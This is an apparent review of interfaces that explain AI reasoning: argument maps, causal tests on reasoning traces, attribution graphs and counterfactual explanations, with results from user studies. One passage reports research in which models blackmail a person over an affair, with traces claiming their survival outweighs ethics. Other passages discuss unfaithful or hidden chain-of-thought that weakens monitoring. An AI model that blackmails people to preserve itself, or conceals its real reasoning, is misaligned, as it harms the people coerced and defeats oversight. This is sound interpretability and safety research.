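Claude 3.7 Sonnet first tags the parts of the problem and its solution. In the tile problem, it would tag the tile size and the two tile counts as facts, "Find the width" as a step, "width = number of tiles × tile size" as a formula, "10 × 6 = 60 inches" as a calculation, and the width as a variable. Another tag marks the final answer, and in test material, a further tag marks the step with a planted error.

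A second request combines the tagged text with a fixed template to produce a web page. The iGraph template shows the given values, intermediate values and result in boxes, connected from left to right by arrows that represent operations. The problem and a short summary stay in a panel on the left. Each variable has the same color throughout, and the user presses a button to reveal the next step. Other templates turn the same tags into plain text, highlighted text or something like program code. The team produced 2,000 pages from 500 solutions, each in four formats.

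An arrow in iGraph represents a narrower claim than one in Graphionale. It might show that 10 times 6 is 60, which the user can check in a second, whereas checking the arrow from "warranty in force" to "must repair the screen" requires judgment. iGraph therefore suits calculations, but most arguments about warranties, diagnoses or policies have no formulas to tag.

The templates keep the layout constant, but a language model still fills them in and could drop or change a step. Zhou and colleagues describe no check for this. Their users found more planted errors with iGraph than with plain text, but if the model dropped a step while filling in a template, the omission would look to users like an error in the original reasoning.

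### Maps the model draws itself

A designer can avoid using a second model by having the first write its reasoning in a format that a program can draw. *ReasonGraph* (Li, Shareghi and Collier, 2025) prompts the model to put each step inside a labeled tag. A rule-based program then converts the tags into a chart and displays it beside the raw text. The paper reports nearly 100% accuracy for properly formatted output, which excludes cases where the model ignores the format.

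The arrows in such a diagram show the model's own account of its reasoning, which can be wrong. ReasonGraph has layouts for six reasoning methods. In one, the model explores several approaches and gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the chart highlights the path with the highest total. The model writes both the options and the scores as part of its response, although the chart looks like the record of a search algorithm.

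Asking a model for an argument map can also change its answers. *Glassbox* (2026) compared four kinds of map with ordinary step-by-step text. On 1,000 common-sense questions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered 90.0% correctly with text and between 86.5% and 91.4% with maps. On another set of questions, two map types lowered its accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

### Fitting a long trace on the screen

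The Graphionale participant suggested maps of at most 20 boxes, but the competition traces averaged 456 statements. *ReasoningLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) handles long traces by drawing two levels. It cuts the trace at words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively", which often signal a change of direction. A language model then groups the pieces into large blocks for steps such as breaking down the problem, reaching an intermediate answer or checking it. Arrows show whether a block continues from another, checks it or backtracks. Opening a block reveals the smaller operations inside, such as recalling a fact or doing a calculation.

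The researchers tested the system on 130 traces for which GPT-5.4 had written reference maps and planted errors. People reviewed every case and discarded unclear ones. Averaged over five models, 75.0% of the blocks that matched a reference block had the right type, and the maps were 69.7% similar to the reference maps. The similarity figure sounds better than it is because the formula divides the number of changes needed to turn one map into the other by the combined size of both. If each map has eight blocks and eight arrows, 69.7% similarity means about ten changes to a map with sixteen parts.

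ReasoningLens also has an automatic auditor that looks for errors. It found only 26% to 48% of the logical errors, depending on which model it used, so an unmarked block could easily contain one.

Another way to save space is to hide the lines of thought that the model abandoned. In traces from reasoning models, Lee and colleagues found that about 80% of the faulty steps had no path to the final answer, so hiding these branches would remove many errors that apparently didn't affect the answer. But the program uses the links between steps to decide which branches were abandoned, so if it misses one, it can hide a step that the conclusion needs.

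### How a neat map can conceal a gap

Unless the model draws its own diagram, the arrows usually show a second model's interpretation of the text. That second model could misrepresent Maya's trace in two ways. It could add the missing premise, "The warranty covers screen failures", as an ordinary box. Or it could draw a supporting arrow from "warranty in force" to "must repair the screen" without marking the support as insufficient. Either way, Maya would see what looks like a complete argument, although the trace did not contain one.

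Some systems deliberately add premises to fill gaps in an argument. The prompt behind the diagrams in Wang and colleagues' co-design sessions allowed the model to add implied premises where the logic needed them. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* generates such premises for every link and warns that some will be trivial. *VeriCoT* (2025) translates each step of a trace into formal logic. When a step doesn't follow from earlier statements, it uses a language model to generate extra premises and keeps those that are consistent with what came before. A false premise can pass that check; for example, "The warranty covers screen failures" would pass even if it were false, because it contradicts nothing in Maya's trace.

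An added premise can be useful if users can see that it was added. If the premise appears in a dashed box labeled "not stated in the trace," Maya has a reason to look it up, which she wouldn't have if the box were solid.

Models still misread links fairly often. Lee and colleagues had pairs of people map 31 traces independently, starting from the same list of statements. Their agreement on the links and link types was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The best of five language models reached only 0.68 against the human maps. The people who made those maps had also written the paper and knew the scheme well, so ordinary readers might agree less.

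Having a person correct the machine's map is of limited help, because people probably leave in some links that they would not have drawn themselves. On a different measure, which combines the share of true links found with the share of drawn links that are true, the best model scored 0.65 against maps that people had drawn from scratch. When a person instead corrected the machine's maps for 30 other traces, the machine scored 0.87 against the corrected versions, though the difference in traces may account for some of the rise. *Beyond the Black Box* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports no accuracy test for its tool VISTA, in which a language model turns a conversation into a tree of reasoning steps.

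Even a perfect reading of the text would not show whether the model used the stated steps to reach its answer. *Glassbox* acknowledges that its maps show the model's stated reasoning and not its internal computation.

### Planting a known gap

A team can measure how often its program conceals gaps by testing it on traces with known gaps. To make these, the team takes traces that people have checked and found complete, deletes from each a premise that a later step needs, and smooths the wording so that the cut doesn't show. The deleted premise must also be absent from the user's question, since the program could otherwise legitimately recover it from there.

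The team then runs the program on the complete and the cut traces. For each cut trace, it records whether the map marks the step as unsupported, restores the missing premise as if the trace had contained it, or links the remaining statements to the step without a warning. Suppose that in 50 cut traces, the program marks 20 gaps, restores 18 premises and links the remaining statements without a warning in 12 cases. Users could not find the 18 restored gaps from the map, and could find the 12 unmarked ones only by judging the links themselves. If the program also reports gaps in 25 of the 50 complete traces, its 20 correct warnings are of little use, because it flags complete traces more often than cut ones.

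The result depends on which premises the test uses. Restoring "a father is a parent" is harmless, so a test full of such premises would make the program look worse than it is. Premises that a model could not have learned, such as the terms of a particular warranty, are more informative, especially if they are false. If Maya's warranty excludes screens and the map has a box stating that it covers them, the program has invented a fact that changes the answer.

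Some material for such tests already exists. Zhou and colleagues used 50 examples of each of nine types of planted error, including a missing step. The reviewers of the ReasoningLens traces kept a planted error only if a reader could identify it from the trace alone and no awkward wording gave it away. That rule would be sensible for gaps too. Graphionale has no trace to cut, so a team would have to remove a clue from the puzzle itself so that the answer no longer follows, then check whether the map still presents a full argument for it.

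A simple safeguard can catch many restored premises in everyday use. The program has to quote the passage behind every box, and ordinary software checks that the passage occurs in the trace. Any box without a matching passage gets a dashed outline. Arrows need a separate check, because the two statements an arrow connects can both appear word for word in the trace without one supporting the other.

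## Finding out which steps produced the answer

An arrow on Maya's warranty map means that one statement supports another. An arrow that means "the model used this step to get there" has to stand for a causal dependency, where removing or changing one part of the input or trace changes a later part of the output. To find such a dependency, a program alters the trace, runs the model again and compares the results.

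### Deleting one step

The simplest alteration is to delete a step and see what the model writes next. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, define the test formally. Take a question q and a trace split into sentences, s₁, s₂ and so on, and let M be the next sentence the model writes after a given text. Step c influences a later step t if and only if

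M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c)

where ≉ means "differs in meaning from". All the other steps stay in place, including any that the model wrote because of step c, so the test detects only direct influence.

The researchers made the model always choose its most probable next token, so that only the deletion could change the sentence. A second language model then rated how similar the old and new sentences were on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or less as a change and ratings of 8 or more as no change, and dropped the rest. They checked 200 sentences by hand and found every judgment accurate.

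The test doesn't work for the step immediately before t. If that step is deleted, the text ends one sentence earlier, and the model writes the deleted sentence again instead of t. Neighboring sentences often depend on each other, so a map built from this test alone would lack many of the arrows between them.

### Can readers see the dependencies?

Levy and colleagues used the test to find out whether people can identify these links by reading. They collected two traces for each of 15 grade-school math problems, one from DeepSeek-R1 and one from Qwen-3, and made 50 questions from these 30 traces. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked, and asked which one of the four would change the target if it were deleted. As a hint, participants saw how the target would begin after the deletion. The 80 participants all had degrees and spoke English as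 their first language, and high scorers earned a bonus.

Participants chose the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. A science background made no detectable difference, and neither did frequent use of AI or more time spent on a question. Scores differed widely between the models, with participants getting 38% on DeepSeek's traces and 21% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. But each of those two figures comes from only about 25 questions, so a few unusual questions could change either one substantially.

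On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants agreed on an answer. The paper's abstract gives the accuracy of these majority answers as 42%, but its results section gives 40%. Only 40% is possible with 25 questions, since ten right answers make 40% and eleven make 44%. Random guessing would get ten or more right about 7% of the time, so even the majority may not have done better than chance.

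One question concerns James, who runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The model has to find his weekly total, which is 540 meters. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the four options are:

- A: an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 meters
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step"
- D: a remark about first understanding the components

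The correct answer is C. Without it, the model would have continued, "So first, maybe I should find ..." B looks like the obvious choice since it contains the number in the target, but deleting it makes no difference, presumably because the 60 meters is also in the question.

### Changes that may not affect the answer

In the James example, the deletion changed how the model organized its work, but it is hard to see how it would have changed the total. In another trace, about a shopper buying 16 glasses, some at a discount, the model has already reached the correct total of $64 when it writes the target sentence, "Wait, is that right?" The influential step is the opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model states the total instead of checking it. At least half the participants chose the step that calculates the discounted price, which sensibly explains where the $64 came from.

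Some changes are even smaller. In a problem about a dance class, the model wrote that 16 divided by 4 is 4. After the deletion, it began to multiply 16 by 0.25. The test counted this as a different step, although the calculation is the same.

The test can also miss a real premise if the trace repeats it. In a problem about sheep, the target sentence multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by 4 to get Charleston's. Most participants chose the statement that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which the calculation needs. But the trace repeats that statement just before the target, so deleting the first copy had no effect. Looking for repeated statements wouldn't have helped participants much, because the trace also gives Seattle's 20 sheep twice, and deleting one of those copies did change the next step.

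Levy and colleagues showed that people can't predict from reading how a deletion will alter the next sentence, which is a good reason not to leave users to work out causal links for themselves. But the models solved all 15 problems, and the researchers did not measure whether any deletion changed an answer. Their result is therefore much weaker evidence that people misjudge which steps the answer depends on, which is the more important question for most users.

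### Resampling from a step

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measures a step's effect on the answer by cutting the trace just before that step and letting the model continue from there 100 times. The continuations can reach different answers because the model chooses its words partly at random. The researchers do the same with the step left in, then compare the two sets of answers. They exclude any continuation that begins with a sentence close in meaning to the removed step, since it shows little about what happens without that step.

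The importance of a step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

importance = Σ p(a) × ln[p(a) ÷ p′(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a without the step, p′(a) is the share with it, and the sum runs over all answers. Suppose the model answers "19" in 80 of 100 continuations with the step and in 30 of 100 without it. In the rest, it answers "20". The importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. The importance would be 0 if the step made no difference. Most users would understand "80 out of 100 with this step, 30 without" much better than 0.58, so an interface should probably show the counts.

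Bogdan and colleagues examine a model's reasoning about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model initially reasons toward 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the right answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model plans to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and the share of continuations that reach 19 rises sharply. An older method, which makes the model answer immediately after each sentence, doesn't detect the importance of sentence 13 because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

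Across 20 traces, sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to be more important than those in which it did calculations. This is probably because once the model has chosen a method, it will usually do the same calculations whichever words it uses. A display that highlights important steps by this measure would direct users to the choice of method, and they could overlook a later arithmetic error.

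The researchers chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On an easy problem such as James's sprints, almost every continuation would reach 540, so every step would score close to zero. The same would happen if the model reached the same wrong answer every time. A low score can therefore mean that the model would reach the same answer another way, so the interface shouldn't label such a step "unused".

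Resampling also takes a lot of compute. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence would take about 14,400 continuations per trace. Using fewer continuations makes the scores noisier. Even with 100 on each side of the comparison, chance can easily produce a difference of up to about 14 percentage points, and with 10 on each side, it can easily produce a difference of 40 points. A product could test only the steps a user asks about, or run the full analysis in advance for a few high-stakes answers.

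### Drawing the results

Bogdan and colleagues released a viewer on the site Thought Anchors that displays a trace as a graph. Each sentence is a node, and more important sentences have larger nodes. Dashed gray lines connect sentences that affect each other, and users can point at a node to inspect its sentence or compare alternative continuations. The researchers call the viewer a proof of concept, and the paper reports no test with users.

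To measure links between sentences, they compared how often a later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears with and without the earlier one. This captures both direct and indirect influence. They also tried blocking the model's access to one sentence while it processed the later ones, which is meant to isolate direct influence. Scores from the two methods had an average rank correlation of only 0.20, where 1 would mean that they ranked the links identically, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this substantial, given the noise and the different kinds of influence involved. But with correlations this low, a designer's choice of method will largely determine which links the interface shows.

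Models often repeat an idea after someone removes it from their reasoning trace. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore removes the idea each time it comes back and counts how many removals it takes, then measures the effect on the outcome when the idea is absent from the whole trace.

They applied this to a test scenario in which models threaten to reveal someone's affair. The traces contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like the motive for the blackmail. But they disappeared after about one to four removals, and their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two equally likely outcomes, 0.003 would be a shift of about four percentage points. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect. An argument map of the trace could reasonably include an arrow from self-preservation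 to the blackmail as a supporting reason, but the arrow would be close to false if it meant causation.

The same paper found that sentences the researchers wrote themselves or copied from elsewhere had small, unstable effects on the model's decision, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had larger effects. This is a reason to be careful with edited traces in general. The comparison covered only insertions, but a deletion can also leave text that the model would have been unlikely to write.

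### Influences missing from the trace

Resampling can show which written steps matter, but the cause of an answer may not be in the trace. Macar and colleagues gave a small reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose the hinted answer. For each, they found a trace that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint.

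They then copied the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint, had the model complete it 100 times, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The share of completions that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, and no single sentence accounted for the hint's influence. The hint had affected many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. The word "Wait", for example, appeared 30% less often in traces written with the hint.

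Highlighting steps would not reveal such an influence to a user, because each step can look reasonable. Removing the hint and running the model again does reveal it, but someone has to suspect the hint first. That is easy in an experiment and much harder when the influence is, say, the applicant's name on a résumé. Macar and colleagues note that models' reasoning about job candidates almost never mentions ethnicity or gender, even when changing the name changes the decision.

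*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists three ways a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought) can be unfaithful. The model may justify an answer after the fact, use the text as scaffolding for a computation that the words don't describe, or encode information in the text that readers can't see. The paper found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, so a designer choosing between their models can't compare the scores directly.

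The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Part of the cause seems to be the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better at this stage can also do more reasoning without writing it down. The trace an interface shows could therefore become less informative after an upgrade even if it reads just as well, so a team should repeat its causal tests whenever the model changes.

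### Graphs of the network itself

Researchers can also skip the trace and examine the computation inside the model. An attribution graph shows which internal components contributed to the model's choice of one token, and how they affected each other. The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model should complete with "Austin".

The individual units inside a language model are often hard to interpret, so researchers usually build a replacement model, which approximates parts of the network with components that are easier to understand. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes software for one common kind, in which a second network learns to reproduce the output of certain layers using features. Features are internal signals that each tend to respond to a recognizable pattern, such as mentions of Texas, and only a few are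 active at a time.

For a given prompt, the software then calculates a weighted link from each active feature to the later features and possible next tokens. The weight is the feature's activation multiplied by its effect per unit of activation, so a feature with an activation of 2 and an effect of 0.3 contributes 0.6. A negative weight means the feature weakens the later one. The software removes the features and links that contribute least. A person or another program then groups related features and names the groups. In a simplified path from the Dallas graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "say Austin".

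*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes the original Dallas graph for the small model Gemma-2-2B, which has 1,182 features even after the software has removed the weaker ones. A published version made by people has 21 features in five named groups, and only 30% of the prompt's influence on the output passes through those groups. The paper's automatic version has 458 features in eight groups and accounts for 53%. A user who sees either version would naturally assume it shows the whole computation.

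The approximation also has gaps. Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8, where 1 would mean that all the influence passed through features the software could represent. The calculation also treats attention, which the model uses to draw on earlier tokens, as fixed, so the graph can show that information about Dallas reached the answer, but not why the model drew on that word.

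Their viewer lets a researcher click on a feature to see the text that activates it most strongly, combine features into groups, and strengthen or weaken a group to see how the output changes. This last control is useful for testing whether a group's label is correct. If a group really represents Texas, suppressing it should make "Austin" less likely.

### How accurate are automatic labels?

Grouping and naming the features of one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, which is far too slow for a product. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a language model to sort the features into named groups based on their descriptions. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a larger one.

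To score the groups, the researchers gave a language model a group's description and ten features, one of which belonged to the group. The model picked the right feature 81% of the time for automatic groups about the size of those people make, and 67% of the time for groups made by people. Chance would be 10%. In a second test, the model had to find the five texts out of ten that activated the group. It scored about 82% for both kinds of group, compared with 50% by chance. A language model wrote the descriptions for both kinds, so the tests compare the groupings and don't show whether people write better labels.

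On 100 questions like the Dallas one, the method found the intermediate step, such as Texas, 97 times. It missed the step twice when it was present, and in the remaining case the graph contained no such step. Arithmetic was harder, and the labels were too coarse to show how the model did the calculation.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) skips the replacement features and works with the model's own units, though it too simplifies the calculation of influence. It groups units that respond to similar parts of the prompt and favor similar outputs. A language model writes several candidate labels for each group, and another predicts the group's behavior from each label. For eight groups in the capitals task, predictions about which input words mattered had an average correlation with the true values of 0.77 for automatic labels and 0.78 for human ones. For predictions about effects on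 the output, the averages were 0.81 and 0.65. The automatic labels had some advantage because the system keeps whichever candidate scores best. Even so, the automatic label for the "say Austin" group scored only 0.44 on input words, compared with 0.67 for the human label.

Birardi and Paulo test labels by suppressing the model's features labeled with one state, city or capital, amplifying the corresponding ones for another, and checking whether the answer switches. With Dallas as the target, the answer switched for 40 of 49 other states with automatic labels and 38 with human labels for the target. It never switched with random features. Across all pairs of states, the success rate was 73%. It was 78% for questions about who wrote a book, 42% for who founded a company and 19% for who painted a famous picture. Some failures may be due more to the model's weak knowledge than to bad labels,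 since it seldom named certain state capitals even without interference. But a designer could not assume that labels that work for capitals will work for medical or legal questions.

None of these four papers reports a test with non-specialists. Language models scored the labels in the first two, Birardi and Paulo measured changes in the model's answers, and Draye and colleagues evaluated whether their software was correct and fast enough. Nobody in these studies checked whether a graph helps a user reject a wrong answer. The examples also mostly use short prompts and small models, and each graph explains one token, whereas a reasoning trace can have thousands.

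In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) suggest a use that would not require users to read the graph. Their program traces the internal computation for a few informative tokens in each sentence of the displayed reasoning, then compares the structure of that computation with the structure of the reasoning. A large mismatch suggests that the displayed reasoning is unfaithful. They report better detection than earlier methods on four datasets. However, the labels in those datasets come from observable signs of unfaithfulness, because nobody has a complete record of the model's real reasoning. A warning based on the score would also not identify a particular step for the user to check.

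### When the interface has only a summary

All these methods need access that many designers don't have. Attribution graphs require the model's internal values, which are available for open models but generally not for commercial ones. Deletion and resampling require the full trace and a way to make the model continue from an edited version. The largest AI companies seem to show users a summary instead of the trace. Levy and colleagues left Claude and ChatGPT out of their study because they could not examine those models' reasoning.

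A summary can still help a reader follow an argument, but its sentences are not the text that the model used while working. It may merge ten steps into one or leave out a change of method. If users delete a sentence from the summary and the answer stays the same, they still don't know whether the model relied on that point. A map drawn from a summary should carry a label such as "summary of the model's stated reasoning".

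A designer in this position can still change the question. If Maya's laptop were a year older, the warranty would have run out before the screen failed, so the answer should change. To check whether it does, the designer can give the model the earlier purchase date and run it several times to allow for randomness.

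## Explaining predictions with causal diagrams and counterfactuals

Changing an input and running the model again, as with Maya's purchase date, is simplest when the model takes a fixed list of inputs, such as income, savings and repayment history for a credit model, or age, weight and blood pressure for a medical model. An interface can show how the prediction depends on each input. But the usual displays are designed for different questions, and the same person can get different advice from them.

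### One loan decision, three displays

Suppose a bank's model scores applicants on their income and savings, both in thousands of pounds:

score = 2 × income + 5 × savings

The model approves anyone with at least 140 points. Ana gets 60 points for her £30,000 income and 60 for her £12,000 in savings. Her total is 120, so the model refuses her.

A feature-importance chart shows how much each input contributed to the result. SHAP, a widely used method, takes the difference between a prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs. If the average applicant earns £40,000, has saved £16,000 and scores 160, Ana's chart has two equal bars, −20 for income and −20 for savings. The chart shows why she scored below average, but not what would get her the loan.

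A "what if" slider changes one input and holds the others fixed. Ana reaches 140 points at an income of £40,000 if her savings stay at £12,000. A counterfactual sentence such as "The model would have approved you at an income of £40,000" usually describes the same calculation.

A causal diagram also shows how the inputs affect each other. Each arrow runs from a cause to a direct effect. Here, one arrow runs from income to savings, and both have arrows to the score. Suppose the savings of people like Ana settle at 0.4 times their income. If she earns £35,000, her savings rise to £14,000, and her score is 70 + 70 = 140. So according to the diagram, Ana needs a raise of only £5,000, not the £10,000 shown by the slider.

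The slider's answer is correct if Ana reapplies the day after her raise, and the diagram's is correct if she waits until her savings have caught up.

Setting a variable from outside is an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(income = 35). The program deletes any arrows into that variable, because its usual causes no longer determine it, and then recalculates the variables that depend on it. If Ana inherits £4,000, the intervention is do(savings = 16). The program deletes the arrow from income to savings, keeps her income at £30,000, and gives her a score of 60 + 80 = 140. Without the deletion, a program might also raise her income to £40,000, because people with £16,000 in savings usually earn that much.

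The slider and the diagram differ even more when an input affects the score only through another input. If the score were 10 × savings, moving the income slider would not change it, but a £5,000 raise would eventually add 20 points by increasing savings.

### Outcome-Explorer and SHAP

*Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) describes a tool that lets people experiment with a causal diagram. An expert first builds the diagram, using software that searches the data for likely causal links and then correcting the result by hand. The tool makes its predictions from the finished diagram, so the arrows match the calculation. Users can set each variable with a dial. If a user sets the property tax in a model of house prices, the arrows leading into it fade, and it stops responding to its causes.

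The researchers compared a diagram-only version to an interface with SHAP charts and input boxes. Eighteen people without machine-learning expertise used both, on data about house prices and diabetes. They had to reach a target, such as lowering a predicted price from $35,000 to $25,000, with as few and as small changes as possible. The same causal model made the predictions in both conditions.

| Average per person | SHAP | Diagram |
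|---|---|---|
| Changes to variables that could not affect the result | 5.68 | 3.00 |
| All changes | 12.74 | 10.21 |
| Self-rated understanding of the model (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 6.11 |

The differences in the first and last rows were statistically significant, but the difference in all changes was not. With either display, people made about seven changes to variables that mattered (the second row minus the first), so the diagram reduced only the pointless changes. People took slightly longer with the diagram, though not significantly so, and trusted the two displays about equally.

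The SHAP charts showed an importance of zero for the pointless variables, but people changed them anyway. Some suspected that these variables might act indirectly through others. This was a reasonable suspicion, since a bar chart does not show whether one variable affects another.

Hoque and Mueller report no accuracy score and did not test whether people could predict the model's output or recognize a wrong prediction, so the study provides no evidence about calibrated trust. They kept their diagrams to roughly five to nine variables, while a real credit model may have hundreds.

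### Adjustable findings on a chest X-ray

An interface can also show what causes a model's output without showing what causes events in the world. *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (Rong, Castner and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to read a chest X-ray in two stages. The model first estimates the probability of each of 13 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. It then uses only those probabilities to choose between pneumonia, congestive heart failure and a normal result. Clinicians could move a slider for each finding they disagreed with.

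An arrow from "fluid around the lungs" to "heart failure" would be correct about this model, since changing the finding can change its diagnosis. In the patient, the arrow would point the other way, because heart failure makes the fluid build up. A clinician knows this, but a patient looking at the same screen might not.

Only five clinicians took part, and each reviewed six images. They agreed with the model's diagnosis 46.4% of the time, although it was right about 75% of the time on those images. The researchers conclude that the clinicians relied too much on the findings behind wrong diagnoses, because the clinicians' settings for 12 of the 13 findings did not differ significantly from the model's. But the model was probably wrong in only seven or eight cases, so even large disagreements could fail to reach significance. The study also had no group without sliders, so it cannot show whether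 adjustable findings helped.

### "If" sentences and "because" sentences

Most products will show a sentence rather than a diagram. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Warren, Keane and Byrne compared counterfactual sentences with causal ones, which use "because". They had 127 people learn to predict the verdicts of an app that estimates whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five facts, including the person's weight and how much they had drunk. For 40 cases, people guessed the verdict and then saw it. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units of alcohol instead of 4. Another read a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group read only the verdict. Everyone then predicted 40 new verdicts without help.

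Over both phases, accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactuals, 61.4% with "because" sentences and 59.0% in the control group. Only the difference between counterfactuals and the control group was significant. Trust differed more, averaging 26.2 out of 40 with counterfactuals, 20.2 with "because" sentences and 23.1 in the control group. Judged by trust alone, counterfactuals would seem much better than "because" sentences, although people's understanding of the app differed little between the two.

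With practice, people also got better at predictions that depended on categories (sex, and whether the stomach was full or empty), but not at those that depended on quantities (weight, drinks and drinking time). Warren and colleagues suggest that advice to move a credit score "from bad to good" may be easier to understand than advice to move it from 3.4 to 4.6.

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, used the alcohol app and an invented one about chemical safety. In their first experiment, 177 people rated counterfactuals as more helpful than "because" sentences but predicted the apps' decisions equally well with either. In the second, 173 people decided for themselves whether they would drive or handle the chemical, and those who had read counterfactuals made more accurate decisions.

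That second result is less encouraging when split by outcome. The reported confidence intervals imply that the counterfactual group was about 15 percentage points more accurate when going ahead was safe, but about 8 points less accurate when it was unsafe. This means they were more willing to go ahead in both situations. Celar and Byrne suggest that a sentence has more force when it mentions the bad outcome, which counterfactuals do in safe cases and "because" sentences do in unsafe ones. A good average score is not enough to recommend a design that makes people more likely to drive when they are over the limit.

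Two further experiments, with 184 and 186 people, used apps that always gave the wrong verdict. People found the explanations less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, and their answers followed the alcohol app's wrong verdicts less closely. They knew enough about drinking to notice that something was wrong, but they couldn't judge a reason like "safe because of its PNEC rating" for an unfamiliar chemical.

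Newer studies have not settled whether counterfactuals help users. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared feature importance, counterfactuals with a single value, counterfactuals with a range of values and no explanation. It did not confirm earlier findings that single-value counterfactuals improve understanding and trust. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes mixed results, with counterfactuals sometimes improving understanding without satisfying people and sometimes doing the reverse.

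One difficulty is choosing which counterfactual to show. Ana could get her loan with £10,000 more income or £4,000 more savings, and programs usually pick whichever change is smallest by some formula. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), the formula's choice matched people's preference in only 63.81% of cases. That figure comes from a pilot with 20 people, but it makes sense that a formula would not account for which change is easier for Ana. When there is nothing the user can change, the "if" and "because" versions differ only in wording, according to *From Facts to Foils* (2025), which tested explanations for automated devices in homes and offices.

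### When users take correlations for causes

A more serious problem is that people use explanations of a model to decide what to do. A model that predicts salaries may have learned that people who wear expensive clothes tend to earn more. The explanation "With expensive clothes, the model would have predicted a higher salary" can then be true, even though buying expensive clothes would not raise the person's actual salary.

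*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) tested whether people make this mistake. It asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third also read a counterfactual for each of nine factors, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. The other factors included an advanced degree, a smart watch, expensive haircuts and a penthouse apartment.

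Everyone rated, from 0 to 100, whether people with each factor earn more and whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary. Compared with the prediction alone, the counterfactuals did not significantly change the first rating but raised the second. For example, people became more willing to recommend an office plant without coming to see it as a better sign of a high salary. Recommendations for a degree or a change of sector did not rise significantly, probably because people already thought these were good ideas.

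The second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the first but gave half of the participants a warning. For those who saw counterfactuals, it explained that "AI systems learn correlations in data", that a factor correlated with higher salary may not cause it, and that the explanations also described these correlations. With the warning, recommendations fell significantly (p = 0.01), to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. But the warning had its own page and appeared again before the questions, so it was much more prominent than a line of small print at the bottom of a screen. Some of the factors were also implausible enough to make people receptive to the warning.

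Charts can have a similar effect. In *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems*, Law, Lo and colleagues (2021) showed 200 people a system's answers to questions such as why Mississippi has a high poverty rate. Other participants had already sorted the answers into reasonable, unreasonable and hard to judge. One unreasonable claim was that few deaths in car crashes lead to high math scores. Some people saw only the claim, while others also saw a scatterplot of the two variables for all US states.

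On a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), the scatterplot raised average agreement with unreasonable claims from −1.44 to −0.47, and with claims that were hard to judge from 0.04 to 0.87. Agreement with reasonable claims hardly changed. At the end, all participants saw a scatterplot of child mortality against an unnamed "Variable X" and rated whether the plot implied that X was a cause. Most groups leaned clearly towards yes, and 46% of all participants said they agreed because the plot showed a correlation.

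A fourth version added a description of the correlation and a warning that correlation is not causation. Compared with the same display without the warning, this version lowered agreement with reasonable claims from 2.13 to 1.65 but did not significantly lower agreement with unreasonable ones. The warning also made people less willing to say that Variable X was a cause, but on average they still agreed that it was.

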